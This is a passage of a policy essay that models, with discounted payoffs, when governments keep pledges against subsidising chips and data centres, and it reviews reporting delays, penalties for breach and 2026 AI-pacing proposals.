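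What holds them back is the future. Suppose a breach goes unseen for L years, after which both countries subsidise for good. Each values next year's payoff at d times this year's, where d is below 1. Keeping the promise is worth 0. Breaking it is worth:

3 × (1 + d + … + d^(L−1)) − (d^L + d^(L+1) + …) = (3 − 4 × d^L) ÷ (1 − d)

The first part is the gain before anyone notices, and the second is the loss afterwards. Restraint is worthwhile if the result is zero or less, which requires 4 × d^L to be at least 3.

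With d at 0.9, a two-year delay gives 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, so restraint is the better choice. Cheating gains 5.7 in the first two years and then loses 8.1. A three-year delay gives 4 × 0.729 = 2.92, so cheating is the better choice, because it gains 8.13 and loses only 7.29. The break-even delay is about two years and nine months.

The victim's loss of 4 affects the decision to sign but not the temptation to cheat. If the other country cheats from the start and the delay is two years, the victim loses 15.7 in total. Without any agreement, both countries would subsidise permanently and each would lose 10. Signing is therefore better if the chance of being cheated is below about 64%. With a three-year delay, the limit falls to 55%.

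### Real reporting delays

Some real delays are close to the limit of two years and nine months. In June 2026 the OECD published data on the subsidies that large manufacturers received in 2024. A payment made in January 2024 would have appeared almost two and a half years later, leaving only a few months for a response. Soft share purchases would not have appeared, because the database doesn't yet count them.

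American states are often slower. Iowa, where Google, Microsoft and others have about 100 data centres, publishes the cost of its tax breaks only every five years. The latest report LeRoy and Tarczynska could find was from 2020, before the AI boom. In Illinois, the number of projects with an exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024, but the state stopped including the revenue loss in its annual report in fiscal 2023, according to a Good Jobs First report that Hong quotes. Texas took 23 months to correct its forecast for fiscal 2025. It then predicted a cost of $1.7 billion for 2030, but already expects to lose almost that much a year.

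The delay also includes the time it takes to respond. The Airbus dispute at the WTO took 15 years to lead to tariffs. With that delay, 4 × d^L is only about 0.8, so cheating would easily be worthwhile. Members of the export-credit arrangement can match a rival's loan within weeks. The biannual progress reports that IISD describes for fossil fuels would limit the reporting part of the delay to months.

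Factory grants should be the easiest subsidies to challenge before payment, because the Commerce Department usually pays companies only as they complete milestones. A pledge could require governments to notify one another before finalizing an award, so that others can object before any money is paid.

Early notice matters because a factory outlasts the subsidy. In the model, the cheat's advantage disappears once the other country responds. But if the factory is still worth 1 a year to the country that built it, that cancels the loss of 1 from mutual subsidies. The cheat is then never worse off for the breach, and an audit after the event can't deter it, however quick.

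### Other payoffs

The payoffs above are assumptions, and the permissible delay changes a great deal with them.

| Case | Gain from subsidising alone | Loss if both subsidise | d | Longest delay at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 years |
| Larger prize | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 year |
| Smaller prize | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 years |
| Costlier subsidy race | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 6 years |
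| Harmless subsidy race | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | None |
| More patient government | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 years |
| Government with a one-in-four chance of losing office each year | 3 | 1 | 0.68 | None |

Advanced chips probably belong near the top of the table, because governments expect large gains from leading the industry. If chipmakers in one country learn as much from foreign production as Thurk and co-authors estimate, a subsidy race may also do less harm than governments fear, which would make restraint harder to sustain. Tax breaks for data centres seem to offer governments smaller gains, since much of the construction would happen anyway.

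The last row assumes that a government doesn't care what happens after it leaves office. Few governments are that selfish, but a minister who opens a factory this year may well leave a successor to deal with the consequences.

### A consequence for breach

The only penalty in the G20 pledge was embarrassment. The simplest alternative is to let the other signatories match a forbidden subsidy, as export-credit lenders do. The model assumes they retaliate permanently, which would be far too harsh for an accounting mistake. Matching could instead last for a fixed period, after which everyone returns to restraint. The period needed to deter a breach depends on how quickly the breach is discovered. In the starting case, four years of matching would deter a breach that lasts one year before anyone responds, but deterring one that lasts two years would take twelve.

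The drawback of matching for chips is that a country punishes another's subsidy by adding its own, and a country that can't afford a chip factory can't make that threat.

A national government could also tax away the benefit to the company. In September 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a federal tax equal to 100% of any state or local tax incentive for a data centre, CPA Practice Advisor reports. If Ohio waived $57.5 million of sales tax on $1 billion of servers, the company would owe the federal government the same amount. The company would save nothing and Ohio would lose the revenue, so the state would have little reason to offer the exemption. A national government could use such a tax to make its states respect a promise they had not signed.

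The tax would also give federal officials a reason to find out what each exemption is worth, information that 14 states don't disclose. It would not cover subsidies from the federal government or other countries, and a company could contest whether cheap land or electricity counts as a tax incentive.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

The most prominent 2026 proposals to restrain AI concern the speed of development, and none appears to cover subsidies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow AI development, does not mention public money.

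In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledges that it would be hard to verify that those states comply.

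*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. None concerns subsidies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also about company conduct. Six AI firms agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A government could adopt all of these measures and still subsidise every chip the companies use.

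One idea that does carry over is Amodei's. He wants evaluators to have the same sort of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. An auditor working in the office that awards chip grants would see a change of terms when officials drafted it, much sooner than a published account would reveal it.

Washington and Beijing could eventually discuss subsidies through their new contacts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, so the two sides may prefer to keep economic disputes out of safety talks. By November they were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for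 the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

### Would voters or rivals defeat it anyway?

Even good checks only help against a government that wants to cheat in secret. Governments that gave in to fuel protests cut prices openly because they wanted motorists to notice. A government that paid for millions of AI subscriptions before an election would also want voters to notice, so an auditor would find nothing that wasn't already public. The threat of foreign retaliation might matter little to that government compared with the votes.

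American opinion makes this less of a danger for now. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to the LessWrong forum post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). But people can dislike the speed of AI and still resent a higher bill for a service they use every day. A pledge would be safest if it stopped governments from subsidising household AI use before many people came to depend on it.

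The objection about rivals is harder to answer. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and josefely makes a similar argument about why a one-sided slowdown fails. Verification can reassure a government that its rival is keeping the promise today, but it can't change how much that government would gain by breaking the promise itself, or its fear that the rival will leave once it pulls ahead. A required notice period of a year or two before withdrawal would give the other side time to prepare, though a country that believed it was losing a race for military power might not wait.

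This objection is much weaker against a promise among American states, or among allies, to stop outbidding one another for data centres. They have no comparable military rivalry, less is at stake, and a federal tax like Moreno's could bind the states even if they didn't trust one another. China and the United States would find it hardest to make such a promise about advanced chips, where public money probably matters most.
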